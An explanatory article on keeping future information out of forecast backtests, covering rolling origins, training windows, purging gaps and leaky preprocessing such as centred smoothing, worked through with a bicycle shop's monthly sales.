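# Backtesting forecasts without look-ahead leakage

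## What it means to test a forecast on past data

In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as if they were still to come. The tester picks a past date, gives the model information that was available on that date, asks for a forecast, and scores it against what happened. Traders backtest rules for buying and selling shares, and economists backtest models of inflation, often calling these "pseudo out-of-sample" tests. Oceanographers and meteorologists do something similar, called hindcasting. In every field, the score is valid only if no information from after the chosen date reaches the model.

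### One forecast and its parts

Take a bicycle shop whose owner wants, on the evening of 31 March 2025, to forecast how many bicycles the shop will sell in April. The forecast origin is the date at which the owner makes the forecast, 31 March. The horizon is how far past the origin the predicted value lies, here one month. The information set is everything actually available to the owner at the origin, such as the shop's sales up to that evening and the supplier's current price list. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write the relation between these parts as

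ŷₜ₊ₕ = g(Xₜ, θ)

where t is the origin, h the horizon, Xₜ the information set, g the model, θ the parameters that the model learns from data, and ŷₜ₊ₕ the forecast.

The information set is easy to get wrong because every piece of data has two dates. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) distinguishes the time a datum describes from the time it becomes available. If the statistics office publishes national retail sales for March in mid-April, that figure is outside the owner's information set on 31 March. Conversely, Easter 2025 fell on 20 April, after the origin, but the owner may use its date because it had been in the calendar for years.

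Now suppose it is January 2026. The owner has monthly sales for 2016 to 2025, has built a model, and wants to know how far to trust it. The usual practice is to split the record into three parts. The model learns its parameters from the training data, say the 96 months from 2016 to 2023. It does not learn other settings, such as how many past months it takes as input, so the owner tries several values and keeps the one that forecasts best on the validation set, the 12 months of 2024. The test set, the 12 months of 2025, is used only for the final score. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the name "test" for data that played no role in development, and count data that helped to choose a setting as development data. Within 2025, the owner can collect twelve forecasts instead of one by moving the forecast origin forward a month at a time. This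 procedure is called a rolling origin.

### Why a good fit is not enough

A test on past data might hold back two years out of ten, even though the model could learn from all ten, because a model's errors on its own training data, called residuals, are a poor guide to how far its forecasts will miss. Training chooses parameters to make the residuals small, whether or not the pattern it finds is real. For example, a polynomial with 96 coefficients passes exactly through 96 monthly totals, but its value for the 97th month can be negative or in the billions. In *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos therefore hold that only data not used in the fitting can show how accurate a forecasting method is.

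Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that an analyst choosing between models should fit them to the whole record and penalise the complicated ones, rather than hold data back. In simple regressions, the Akaike criterion in effect multiplies the mean squared residual by e^(2k/T), where k is the number of parameters and T the number of observations. For 12 parameters and 96 months, the factor is about 1.28. The harsher Schwarz criterion uses T^(k/T), which is about 1.77. Diebold adds that splitting the record lets the analyst tinker with the date of the split as well.

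The argument is strong for small statistical models. It is weaker when nobody can count the relevant parameters or refit the model on a known set of observations, as with a panel of experts or a language model trained on much of the web. Diebold himself still considers out-of-sample comparisons useful for learning how competing models performed in particular historical episodes, provided the analyst uses the data as they stood at the time.

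### Why people do not simply wait

The cleanest test is to make forecasts today and wait for the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard but note that it can take months or years. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, also prefers a true advance test but concedes that "you might not be able to wait that long". The shop's owner would need a year to collect twelve monthly misses, and by then might have replaced the model. A backtest on 2025 yields the twelve misses in an afternoon, and the owner can repeat it on the same months for every new model. But a backtest lacks the live test's guarantee that the forecaster can't see the outcomes, because in January 2026 the owner has the answers in the same file as the inputs and has to keep them apart.

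### Look-ahead leakage

Look-ahead leakage, or leakage for short, is the use of information from after the forecast origin in training, tuning, pre-processing or forecasting. Finance writers call this look-ahead bias; *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), for instance, requires that a valid trading rule depend only on information available at the time. Leakage usually gives a model a better score than it could have earned live.

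Under Fonseca's formal definition, a forecast must stay exactly the same when any datum that became available after the origin is changed and everything is run again. To test this, the owner could replace April's sales of 420 bicycles with 4,200 and repeat the whole procedure with 31 March as the origin, including the cleaning, scaling and tuning. If the April forecast changes at all, something has leaked. If it doesn't, the owner knows only that this change on this date exposed no leak. Fonseca proves that no program can certify every possible data pipeline as free of leakage. But if a schedule, rather than the data values, determines when each datum becomes available, a quick automatic check can certify the pipeline, provided the date stamps are correct.

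Two problems besides leakage can make a model do worse in use than in its test. One is overfitting, which means learning noise in legitimate data. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) gives a deliberately silly example of a rule that buys every New York stock with S as the third letter of its ticker symbol and bets against every stock with U there. The rule made money from 1963 to 1988 and did even better from 1989 to 2015. It was chosen from thousands of possible letter combinations, and among so many, some will do well in both periods by luck. A clean backtest exposes most overfitted models because noise seldom repeats. Leakage instead raises the backtest score, because the later information that invalidates the test also helps the model do well on it.

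The other problem is that the world can change after the test. If a rival opens across the street in January 2026, the owner's score for 2025 was valid but no longer applies. Econometricians call a sudden change of this kind a structural break, and machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift. In finance, forecasters can cause the change themselves, because traders who act on a pattern tend to erase it. So poor live results don't prove that the backtest had leakage; the owner would first have to rule out bad luck, overfitting and the new rival.

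### Five routes for later information

Later information can reach a model by five routes, and a precaution against one of them does little about the rest.

Leakage enters most plainly through the training rows, the individual past cases from which a model learns. An analyst who randomly splits the shop's 120 months into training and test sets may train on May 2025 and then "forecast" April 2025. Ordinary cross-validation, which splits data into parts and tests on each part a model trained on the others, has the same problem whenever it ignores time order. *Agentic Trading* (2026), on language-model agents in financial markets, identifies this as an entry point for leakage. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a less visible form, which can occur when one model learns from many shops whose records end at different dates. A longer record can then expose the model to the effects of a shock, such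 as the COVID-19 pandemic, that came after another shop's record ends.

Computed features can leak future data even when every row is in its proper place. Suppose the shop sold 300 bicycles in February, 330 in March and 420 in April. To smooth the series, the analyst replaces each month with a centred average, the mean of that month and its two neighbours. The value for March is then (300 + 330 + 420) / 3 = 350. A model that receives this value together with the February and March sales can recover April's sales as 3 × 350 − 300 − 330 = 420. A trailing average over January to March would not leak April's sales. Scaling the series by the mean of the whole record is a milder form of the same mistake.

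Leakage from revised data is harder to notice because the dates look right. Agencies and companies correct their figures, and databases often keep only the finalised data, the values after all revisions. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its earnings for 1998 to 2001; many databases no longer contain the original numbers. A backtest with an origin in 2000 that uses the corrected earnings gives its model information that no investor had at the time. Using a data vintage, the dataset exactly as it stood at the forecast origin, prevents this. Diebold notes that revisions do not affect many financial series but matter a great deal for most macroeconomic ones. Web pages can also leak later information when a publisher updates the text but keeps the old date.

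A pretrained model may already contain the later information. A language model whose training data run to 2025 can answer a question about the 2024 US presidential election, posed as if it were still October 2024, without forecasting anything. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes how such a model may "recall" outcomes from its training data. Zhang and Stadie, in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), attribute the problem to the forecast origin coming before the training cutoff, the date after which the model has supposedly seen no data. The forecast can therefore be contaminated even if the tester supplies only old documents. Inspecting the code would reveal a centred average, but it cannot rule out this kind of leak.

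The fifth route is the researcher's own choices. Arnott and colleagues note that researchers "have lived through the hold-out sample". An analyst who remembers the lockdowns of 2020 may add a lockdown variable to a model, run it from an origin in 2019, and report that it forecast 2020 well. Even if every number in the data were of the right vintage, the idea for the variable would still come from events after the origin. Reworking a model after it has failed on the test set has a similar effect, because the test results then shape the model.

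Hindsight can also affect which questions are chosen. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester in 2025 who asks a forecaster to predict, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The tester includes the question because the answer is known. But the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health.

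### Two scores and a yardstick

For a numerical forecast the usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. With n forecasts ŷᵢ and actual values yᵢ,

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

Suppose the model forecast 400, 430 and 450 bicycles for April, May and June 2025, and the shop sold 420, 410 and 490. The misses are 20, −20 and 40, their squares average 800, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is about 28 bicycles. A lower RMSE is better. Squaring gives one large miss more weight than several small ones that add up to the same total. The RMSE is in the units of the series, so averaging it across a bicycle shop and a seller of screws would be meaningless. Armstrong advises forecasters not to use the mean squared error, the quantity under the root, at all.

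The Brier score is the common score for forecasts that state a probability. It is the average of (pᵢ − oᵢ)², where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Neither number means much without a comparison. The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which uses the last known value as the prediction. For the same three months it gives 330, 420 and 410, with an RMSE of about 70, so the model's 28 looks respectable. But no-change is easy to beat here because bicycle sales rise every spring. For seasonal series, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend comparing against the value from the same season a year earlier. For some other series, no-change is very hard to beat. It is the best possible forecast for a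 random walk, where each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise, and share prices come close to that. If a backtest on such a series beats no-change by a wide margin, the tester has good reason to look for a leak.

For rare events, the benchmark is the base rate, how often the event usually happens. Armstrong retells the case of J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant whose 1884 tornado forecasts were right 917 times out of 934 (98.2%). Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 920 times (98.5%). But it would have missed all 14 tornadoes, while Finley warned of 11, so the benchmark also has to suit the purpose of the forecast.

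The benchmark a forecast is compared against can also leak future information. The share of tornadoes among Finley's 934 cases was unknown until the last case was over, so a fair base rate would have to come from earlier records. A no-change forecast is safer because it needs only one number, but if the series is later revised, that number must be the version available when the forecast was made.

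## Rolling-origin retraining and temporal splits

A rolling origin yields many forecasts, so a single odd month cannot decide the result. Testers usually retrain the model at each origin. Hewamalage and colleagues name Armstrong and Grohman (1972) among the first to describe this procedure. Other researchers call it time-series cross-validation or prequential evaluation, and traders call it walk-forward testing. The difficulty is deciding which rows of data the model may learn from at each origin.

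### The procedure

Let t be the forecast origin and h the horizon in months. The model trains on pairs (xₛ, yₛ₊ₕ), where xₛ is the set of features computed from data up to month s and yₛ₊ₕ is the target value h months later.

1. Fix the horizon, the first and last origins, the step between origins, and the list of settings to try, before computing any score.
2. At origin t, collect the information set and compute the features from it alone.
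3. Keep only the training pairs whose targets are already known, which means those with s + h ≤ t.
4. Tune the model. Set aside the most recent of these pairs for validation, train each candidate setting on earlier pairs, and keep the setting with the lowest validation error. The earlier pairs must have targets that were known when the validation stretch began.
5. Refit the model with the chosen setting on all the pairs from step 3.
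6. Give the model xₜ and store its forecast ŷₜ₊ₕ.
7. Compare the forecast with yₜ₊ₕ and store the error.
8. Move to the next origin and return to step 2. After the last origin, compute the RMSE from the stored errors.

*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which forecasts cannot be changed once issued and are scored only after the outcome's date has passed. In a backtest, the code has to enforce this. At origin t, only step 7 may read anything that became available after t.

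The origin must also be a time when someone could have run the model. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model whose inputs include summary statistics for the whole current day, so nobody can run it before midnight. If its users work from nine to five, they get a same-day forecast, although the backtest scored it as a next-day forecast.

### A worked example

The bicycle shop has 120 monthly sales totals, from January 2016 (month 1) to December 2025 (month 120). The owner now wants forecasts three months ahead, because the supplier needs that much notice, and places origins at months 84 to 117 (December 2022 to September 2025). The first origin gives a forecast for month 87 and the last gives one for month 120. That makes 117 − 84 + 1 = 34 forecasts.

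Suppose the model is a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and its features are the latest 12 monthly totals. The setting to tune is the penalty strength. Each pair needs 12 months of history, so the first pair has feature month 12.

At origin 84, the last usable pair has feature month 81, because its target is the sales of month 84. The targets of pairs 82 and 83 are the sales of months 85 and 86. Both pairs have features from before the origin, so a split by feature date alone would include them and train the model on sales that had not happened yet. The owner drops both pairs and keeps pairs 12 to 81, 70 in total.

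Tuning within the training data needs the same care. The owner validates on the latest 12 pairs, with feature months 70 to 81. The first validation forecast is made in month 70, when sales are known only up to that month, so the inner training pairs must stop at feature month 67. The owner drops pairs 68 and 69, whose targets are the sales of months 71 and 72, leaving 56 pairs for training.

Suppose penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10 give validation RMSEs of 46, 41 and 44 bicycles. The owner chooses a penalty of 1 and refits the regression on all 70 pairs. The refit restores pairs 68 and 69 and adds the 12 validation pairs, because all their targets are known by month 84. The refitted model forecasts 305 bicycles for March 2023, the shop sells 290, and the owner records an error of 15. At origin 85, pair 82 becomes usable, every boundary moves forward a month, and the owner repeats the tuning.

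| Origin | Inner training pairs | Left out of tuning | Validation pairs | Pairs for the refit | Month to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (Dec 2022) | 12–67 | 68–69 | 70–81 | 12–81 (70 pairs) | 87 (Mar 2023) |
| 85 (Jan 2023) | 12–68 | 69–70 | 71–82 | 12–82 (71 pairs) | 88 (Apr 2023) |
| 117 (Sep 2025) | 12–100 | 101–102 | 103–114 | 12–114 (103 pairs) | 120 (Dec 2025) |

The 34 errors carry less information than 34 independent ones would. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, a description of free forecasting software, notes that errors at horizon h are correlated with those up to h − 1 steps away, even when the forecasts are as good as possible. If demand jumps unexpectedly in June 2024 and stays high, the forecasts made in March, April and May will all miss in the same direction. Only 12 of the 34 origins (months 84, 87, 90 and so on to 117) have horizons that do not overlap one another.

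The owner could have set the first origin earlier, at month 60, which would give 58 forecasts, or later, at month 108, which would give 10. Clark and McCracken (2011) describe the trade-off in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*. An early start gives more forecasts and so more evidence about accuracy, while a late start gives the model more data to learn from, which probably makes each forecast better. They found the literature "largely silent" on the best place to split.

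The step between origins also determines which weekdays each horizon is tested on. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) places 48 origins seven days apart and forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses from each, which gives 54,720 forecasts per model. All 48 origins fall on a Sunday, so every next-day forecast is for a Monday and the next-day score doesn't measure accuracy on weekends. A step of, say, eight days would have covered the whole week with a few fewer origins.

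### Tashman's review and the choice of origins

For a long time forecasters argued about which series to test on and which error measure to use, and gave less thought to how to run the test itself. The standard treatment of that question is Tashman's (2000) review, *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Tashman argued that this neglect had made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare. The review covers choices including where to split the series, whether to move the origin, whether to re-estimate the model as it moves, and whether to drop old data. For a single series, it recommends rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and more than one test period. For forecasting competitions, which pool many series, it recommends precisely described groups of similar series that differ from those in other groups.

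Hewamalage and colleagues note that a fixed-origin test, in which all forecasts start from one date, is quick and simple, and that it suits competitions because the organisers can withhold the outcomes. It is weaker on a single series. If the shop's owner forecasts each month of 2025 from December 2024, the test contains only one forecast at each horizon, from one month ahead to twelve. Averaging the twelve errors mixes easy short-range forecasts with hard long-range ones, and the error for December reflects a single Christmas.

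With a single split, the model may also be out of date by the time it is evaluated. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), on air pollution, describes a single split in which training at the median European station ended about 637 days before the evaluation began. Rolling origins with monthly refits avoid that delay, and *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) found that switching from a single split to rolling origins can change which model performs best.

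### Updating the inputs or re-estimating the model

Each time the origin moves forward, the tester can feed the new data to the existing model as inputs, which Tashman calls updating, or re-estimate the model's coefficients, which Tashman calls recalibration. If the owner fits the regression at month 84 and updates it at month 90, the features include the sales of months 85 to 90 but the coefficients still date from month 84. This is legitimate because neither the coefficients nor the inputs use data from after the origin. Applying coefficients from month 90 at origin 84 would leak six months of sales.

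According to Hewamalage and colleagues, people who use traditional statistical models, such as exponential smoothing, normally refit at every origin, while machine-learning practitioners mostly give the existing model new inputs and retrain it occasionally. Computing time explains much of the difference. Refitting a regression 34 times takes seconds, but retraining a large model for every five-minute reading is impractical. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for epidemic forecasting, compromises by retraining each model from scratch every 8 time steps and using it for the next 8 origins. Each retraining uses the latest 100 observations, the first 80 for training and the last 20 for validation.

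The best retraining schedule for a backtest is the one the forecaster will follow in use. If the shop's owner plans to retrain only each January, a backtest that retrains monthly will probably score too well. The same goes for tuning. The worked example tunes at every origin, but the owner could instead tune once on early data and keep those settings. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* recommends choosing lags, features and penalties in an earlier development period and freezing them before the final rolling period begins. Both designs avoid leakage. Tuning at every origin tests the tuning along with the rest of the owner's routine, while freezing the settings takes less computing and is easier to check.

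### Expanding and sliding windows

A tester who refits a model has to decide how much past data to keep. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) defines the two usual options using an initial window of length w and a step s. An expanding window grows from [0, w] to [0, w + s]. A sliding window moves from [0, w] to [s, w + s], keeping its length fixed. In the worked example, the window expands from 70 pairs to 103. With a sliding window of 70 pairs, the last refit, at origin 117, would use only pairs 45 to 114.

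An expanding window suits short series because it keeps all the past observations. A sliding window suits series whose behaviour changes, because a model trained on old data can learn patterns that no longer hold. If the shop moved to larger premises in 2019, including sales from before the move may make the forecasts worse. The choice makes little difference to methods such as exponential smoothing, which give the distant past almost no weight. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a combination for short series, in which the window expands at first and starts to slide once it is long enough.

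Sliding windows also help diagnose why a model's performance changes. With an expanding window, a model may do better in 2025 than in 2023 because the months were easier to forecast or because it had 33 more pairs to train on. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), on ranking shares by expected return, uses sliding windows of 500 trading days because a constant sample size separates the effect of market conditions from the effect of having more data. The drawback is a smaller sample, which in the shop's backtest averages 70 pairs per refit, compared with 86.5 for the expanding window. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, describes using a sliding window as trading some accuracy for robustness to drift.

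Econometricians call these designs the recursive, rolling and fixed schemes. West and McCracken (1995) define all three for forecasts at any horizon in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, and Clark and McCracken use the same three. In the notation used here, the parameters θ minimise the sum of (yₛ₊ₕ − g(xₛ, θ))² over a set of training pairs that differs between schemes.

| What happens as the origin t moves | Forecasters' name | Econometricians' name | Training pairs at origin t |
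|---|---|---|---|
| Refit on everything so far | Expanding window | Recursive scheme | 1 to t − h |
| Refit on a constant number of recent pairs | Sliding window | Rolling scheme | The latest ones, ending at t − h |
| Fit once at the first origin R, then only update inputs | Updating without recalibration | Fixed scheme | 1 to R − h |

The sums end at t − h or R − h, not at the origin. By the same rule, the shop's training pairs ended at month 81.

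Economists call a forecast "rolling" when it drops old data, but a rolling origin, as forecasters use the term, may keep all of it. The fixed scheme also differs from a fixed origin, because under the fixed scheme the forecaster keeps making new forecasts from new data, and only the coefficients stay the same.

The fixed scheme is the right choice for detecting when a model has stopped working. Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, recommend it for all such tests. A model that keeps refitting starts to learn from the data after the break, which shrinks the difference between its errors before and after. The fixed scheme keeps the coefficients estimated before the break, so the difference stays as large as possible.

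### Walk-forward testing in finance

Traders have their own version of this procedure, walk-forward analysis, which *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits to Robert Pardo, whose book on trading systems appeared in 1992. The trader optimises a strategy's settings on one window of data, simulates trading with those settings on the next window, then moves both windows forward and repeats. The strategy has to succeed repeatedly in different market conditions, rather than once in a lucky period. Lopez de Prado (2018), in *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, treats walk-forward as the narrow sense of "backtest", a simulation of how a strategy would have performed in the past.

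*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* shows how quickly such a design uses up data. Each round trains on 500 trading days, chooses a model on the next 60, discards 20 and tests on 125. Four rounds take 1,080 of the 1,161 days available, and a fifth would need 1,205. The four test blocks are consecutive, so together they cover 500 continuous days of simulated trading.

A trading strategy may hold shares from one day to the next. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) warns that strategies whose results depend on earlier trades can look too good if their positions carry over from the training window into the test window. A position opened and tuned in the training window may then earn its profit in the test window. The tester should therefore start each test window from a standard state, for instance with no open positions.

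### Gaps, purging and embargoes

The shop's owner applies the rule s + h ≤ t at every origin, so the backtest needs no separate gap. Testers who train once and then test on a long block often express the rule as a gap between the training and test data. Li requires a gap equal to the horizon, even when all the training data come before the test data. Gogas removes h − 1 rows from the end of the training period. The two rules agree because Li counts the months from the last training pair to the first test pair, while Gogas counts the pairs left out between them. Pairs 81 and 84, for example, are three months apart, with two pairs between them. Gogas's program does not set this gap automatically, so a user who forgets to set it trains on targets from after the first test origin.

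The gap is just as necessary when the target covers several periods. If the owner forecasts total sales over the next three months, the test target at origin 84 is the sum of months 85, 86 and 87. The target of pair 83 is the sum of months 84, 85 and 86, so it shares two months with the test target. Pair 82 shares one month, and pair 81 shares none. Li shows that if monthly values are independent, two sums over h months that start d months apart have a correlation of (h − d)/h, which falls to zero at d = h. Even if sales were pure noise, the targets of neighbouring pairs would therefore have a correlation of 2/3, and those of pairs two months apart would have a correlation of 1/3.

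Finance writers call the removal of such overlapping pairs purging. An embargo removes a further stretch of training data as a precaution, and it matters most when training data lie on both sides of the test block. Suppose the owner tests on the pairs with feature months 49 to 60, all of 2020, and trains on the other years. Purging removes pairs 47 and 48 before the block and pairs 61 and 62 after it, because their three-month targets overlap those of the test pairs. Purging keeps pair 63, but its features are the sales of months 52 to 63, which all fall within the months that the test targets cover. An embargo would remove it and some of the pairs that follow.

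*Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) uses purged cross-validation of this kind. It cuts the sample into equal intervals, tests on each in turn, trains on the rest and deletes five days of data around each test interval. This tests every day in the sample, which a rolling origin cannot do. However, the model sometimes trains on data from after the test interval, a disadvantage the paper acknowledges. This can be valid only under certain conditions.

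*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* uses a 20-day gap between training and test data because its features look back over up to 20 days. Without the gap, the inputs of the first test days would overlap the last training days. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) requires the gap to exceed the sum of the longest feature window (60 trading days), the longest horizon (20 days) and a further allowance, and uses 140 days. It places one such gap before the validation block and another before the test block. Each block has only 126 days, so every round discards more days (280) than it validates and tests on (252).

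When all the training data come before the test data, these wider gaps are not needed to prevent look-ahead leakage. A trader on the first test day would have known the previous 20 days too, and could have trained on them as long as the targets were known. A wide gap makes the test set closer to independent of the training set, which helps a tester who wants to know whether the model has learnt anything general. A tester who wants to know how the model would have done in use should leave out only the pairs with unknown targets, because a wider gap makes the model staler than it would have been and probably makes its score a little worse. For the shop, a gap of 12 feature months plus the three-month horizon would remove more than a year of data at each boundary.

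### Slips that survive a correct split

A tester can put every training row before every test row, with the right gap, and still let the test period influence the model.

A rolling backtest can still leak information if the model is tuned on the test period. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (2026), which forecasts market volatility, has a careful rolling design. It never shuffles the data, feeds in each new observation as it arrives, and refits every six observations. But for each type of neural network and each asset, it tries nine architectures with three random seeds each, chooses the one with the lowest average error over the evaluation period, and reports that architecture's error on the same period. The paper discloses this, but its figures are still the best of nine attempts, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which architecture to pick.

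Early stopping can also leak test outcomes, though less visibly. Many neural networks learn in repeated passes over the training data, and early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling. If the held-out data are the test months, the test outcomes determine when training ends, even though no test row enters the training set. The household electricity study avoids this by reserving the 180 days before its test period for early stopping and tuning.

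Every other choice that depends on the data, including which variables to use, also belongs inside the loop. Gogas measured the effect in an example with 80 rows and 120 predictors of pure noise, using the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Choosing the predictors once, on all the training rows, and then cross-validating gave 0.77 for a model with no predictive ability. Choosing them again in each fold, from that fold's training rows, gave 0.42. Earlier versions of Gogas's program chose the predictors once, before cross-validation. This never involved the final test set, but it could inflate the cross-validation scores used to choose the model.

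Leakage can also occur when the data contain many related series. Suppose the shop belongs to a chain of 40, and an analyst trains one model on the complete records of 30 shops and tests it on the other ten. This split leaks information even though no test shop appears in the training data, because the training data include the 30 shops' sales for 2025. If fine weather sold bicycles everywhere that spring, and the features include the date, the model can learn that spring 2025 was good and use that to predict sales at the other ten. Gogas's program instead splits such data by date, keeping all the units together, and the household electricity study uses the same 48 origins for all 38 houses. Holding out whole shops makes sense if the owner wants to know how the model would do in a newly opened shop, but even then the records of the other shops must stop at the forecast origin.

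The last mistake is using the test set more than once. Gogas simulated 200 data sets in which the target was a random walk, so no model could truly beat the no-change forecast, and trained ten models on each. Picking the model with the best test score and comparing it with no-change produced a false success in 32% of the data sets. Much of this was ordinary luck, since a model chosen properly, on the training data alone, still beat no-change in 21% to 25% of them. Also requiring a statistically significant lead reduced false successes to between 0 and 1%. Choosing on the test set therefore added 7 to 11 percentage points to the false success rate, even with only ten models.

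A rolling origin does not prevent leakage from repeatedly tuning a model on the same test outcomes. Month 87 can properly be a test outcome at origin 84 and part of the training data at origin 87. But if the owner runs the whole backtest, dislikes the score, changes the features and runs it again, all 34 outcomes have helped to shape the model. Li's remedy is to nest the tuning, so that an inner layer selects the settings and a later outer stretch, not used for any selection, confirms the result. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* formally requires a strategy to pass its walk-forward rounds before anyone opens the final data.

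The shop's owner could experiment freely with origins 84 to 105, whose outcomes run to December 2024 (month 108), and save later origins for a final test. That test would start at origin 108. The owner has to drop origins 106 and 107 because a forecaster in October or November 2024 could not have used December's results to choose a model. That leaves ten forecasts for the final test, which the owner can run only once.

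## Smoothing, interpolation and derived quantities computed from the past only

Splitting data by date puts every row on the correct side of the forecast origin, but values within a row can still depend on data from the other side. Analysts usually smooth the data, fill gaps, rescale it or subtract its trend before giving it to a model, and they often process the whole record before splitting it. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) lists this as a type of leakage called "preprocessing leakage", in which training and test data influence each other because they were processed together.

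The same steps are harmless in a description of the past. Hossain and Gani (2026), in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, study meltwater lakes on the Greenland ice sheet, which may drain quickly, drain slowly, refreeze or disappear under snow. They see nothing wrong with using the whole season's data to record what each lake did. Using all of that data is wrong when the question is how early in the season anyone could have known a lake's fate.

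### Forecasting pure noise

Consider a series that nobody can forecast. Monthly totals scatter independently around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of σ, and xₜ is the distance of month t's total from that mean. The best possible forecast is always the mean, and its RMSE is σ. Now suppose an analyst smooths the series with a centred three-point average,

mₜ = (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ + xₜ₊₁) / 3

The variance of mₜ is σ²/3. Its covariance with xₜ₊₁ is also σ²/3, because xₜ₊₁ is one of the three terms and is independent of the other two. The correlation between this month's average and next month's value is therefore

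(σ²/3) / (σ × σ/√3) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58

The squared correlation is 1/3, so a regression on mₜ appears to predict a third of the variance of pure noise. If σ is 30 bicycles, the RMSE falls from 30 to 24.5.

Adding more columns makes the leak worse. If the model also has the raw value xₜ, it can compute 3mₜ − xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁. Next month's value accounts for half the variance of that sum, and the RMSE falls to 21.2. If the model has xₜ₋₁ too, it recovers next month's value exactly, as in the earlier example of the shop's April sales, and the RMSE is zero. Withholding the raw values does not remove the leak, because the difference between two successive averages, mₜ − mₜ₋₁, equals (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ₋₂)/3, which alone explains half the variance of xₜ₊₁.

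A wider window leaks less through any single average, since an average of w points explains only 1/w of the variance. But a seven-point centred average dated t − 2, before the forecast origin, still includes month t + 1, so a model that has it and the raw values can recover xₜ₊₁ exactly. To stop the leak, the analyst has to delay the average by three months, its half-width, which turns it into a trailing average.

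A model trained on such columns also does badly in live use. At a real origin xₜ₊₁ does not exist yet, and many programs shorten the window at the end of the data, which gives mₜ = (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ)/2. The model still applies the formula it learnt, 3mₜ − xₜ − xₜ₋₁, so it forecasts the mean of the last two months. Its RMSE is then √1.5 × σ, or 36.7 bicycles, which is worse than always forecasting the series mean, even though its backtest error was zero.

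Filling gaps by linear interpolation leaks in the same way. If the total for month t is missing, the filled value is (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₊₁)/2, which has a correlation of 0.71 with xₜ₊₁. Doubling the filled value and subtracting xₜ₋₁ gives xₜ₊₁ exactly. If the shop had lost its total for March 2025, interpolation between February's 300 and April's 420 would give 360, and 2 × 360 − 300 = 420. Longer gaps leak more, because the last filled value in a gap of g months gives a weight of g/(g + 1) to the next real value. For a three-month gap, that weight is 3/4 and the correlation is 0.95.

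### Backward-looking versions and what they cost

Each common step has a version that uses only data up to the date of the row.

| Step | Version that leaks | Version that uses only the past | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Centred window | Trailing window | Delayed response |
| Missing values | Interpolation between both neighbours | Last value carried forward | Stale values |
| Scaling | Mean and spread of the whole record | Mean and spread up to t, or of the training data | Unstable early values, or values outside the expected range |
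| Outlier removal | Comparison with a centred window | Comparison with a trailing window | Loses the start of real jumps |
| Seasonal adjustment | Seasonal factors from all years | Factors from the years up to t | Noisier factors |
| Trend removal | Two-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter | One-sided filter | Delay, and a less clean separation of trend and cycle |
| Estimating a hidden state | Kalman smoother | Kalman filter | Less accurate estimates |
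| Wavelet or mode decomposition | One decomposition of the whole record | A new decomposition at each date | Distorted end points, more computing |

Hossain and Gani replaced the first four steps in processing daily satellite records of 1,000 lakes with versions that use only past data. Their 12-day centred average, dated two days before a lake drained, had included several days after the drainage. A trailing average removes as much noise but responds about six days later, half the width of the window. This delay can only make an outcome seem recognisable later than it is, so their estimates are cautious. All the replacements together reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

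The same delay appears in monthly data. If sales jump from 300 to 360 in May and stay there, a three-month trailing average is 320 in May, 340 in June and 360 in July. The centred average reaches each of these values one month earlier, so it starts to rise in April, before sales do.

Carrying the last value forward fails at the start of a record because there is no earlier value. Filling backwards from the first observation would leak future data, so Hossain and Gani use constants based on physical knowledge. Carrying values forward also means the model's input doesn't distinguish a fresh value from one that is ten days old, unless an extra column gives the age of the last real observation.

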